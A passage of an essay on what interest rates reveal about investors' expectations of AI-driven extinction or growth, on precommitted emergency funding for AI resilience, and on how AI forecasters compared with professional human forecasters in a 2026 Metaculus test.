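Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%, and so would growth of 7% with no risk of extinction. Interest rates can therefore show whether investors expect AI to cause either extinction or very fast growth, but not which of the two they expect. When the three economists first made this argument in 2023, rates looked too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within about thirty years.

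This suggests that someone who fears extinction could profit by betting that interest rates will rise, provided that other people become afraid while there is still time to spend the money. But that is a bet on other investors' opinions, and it has the same timing problem that ruined Tony Dye's career.

Someone who foresees extinction could also borrow money now, since they would not have to repay it if extinction came first, but the advantage is small. Someone who borrows $100 for ten years at 5% will owe $163. If there is a 10% chance of extinction before then, the average repayment falls to $147, as if the interest rate were 3.9%. That might justify spending slightly more on a holiday, but not spending one's pension, which there is a 90% chance of needing. It is therefore consistent to put the danger at 10% and keep saving.

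### Preparing for the version nobody foresaw

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* recommends that forecasters shift some of their effort from predicting exactly how AI will go wrong to improving the ability to respond to emergencies of any kind. The real threat may not be on anyone's list, and defending against a listed threat can make a different one more likely. If a country defends itself well against AI-designed germs, an attacker may choose another weapon.

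The article also suggests that funders commit money in advance. A funder might promise to release $100 million if a cyberattack using AI does more than $1 billion of damage, or as soon as a trusted forecast puts the chance of such an attack at 5%. A funder who thinks one very unlikely can still agree, because the promise will probably cost nothing. The World Food Programme's payments before the flood in Bangladesh worked similarly.

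This is sensible for dangers that leave people able to respond, but it would be little help against a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence, where the only useful precaution is prevention. The article does not call for fewer forecasts. Its author works for a forecasting organisation, and the article suggests putting $1 million behind each of 100 prediction-market questions about AI.

AI may soon make good forecasts easy to get. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals scored only 0.26 points per question higher, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. These questions had answers within months, so the result does not establish that AI can predict its own long-term effects. Gemini's losses in Elm Wealth's trading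 game also suggest that a system that forecasts better will not necessarily act better on its forecasts.

AI forecasters could nevertheless watch thousands of possible dangers at once and update their estimates every day, which no human team could manage. That would make promises like the $100 million fund easier to carry out. Someone would still have to provide the money and decide beforehand what to do when the estimate reached 5%.
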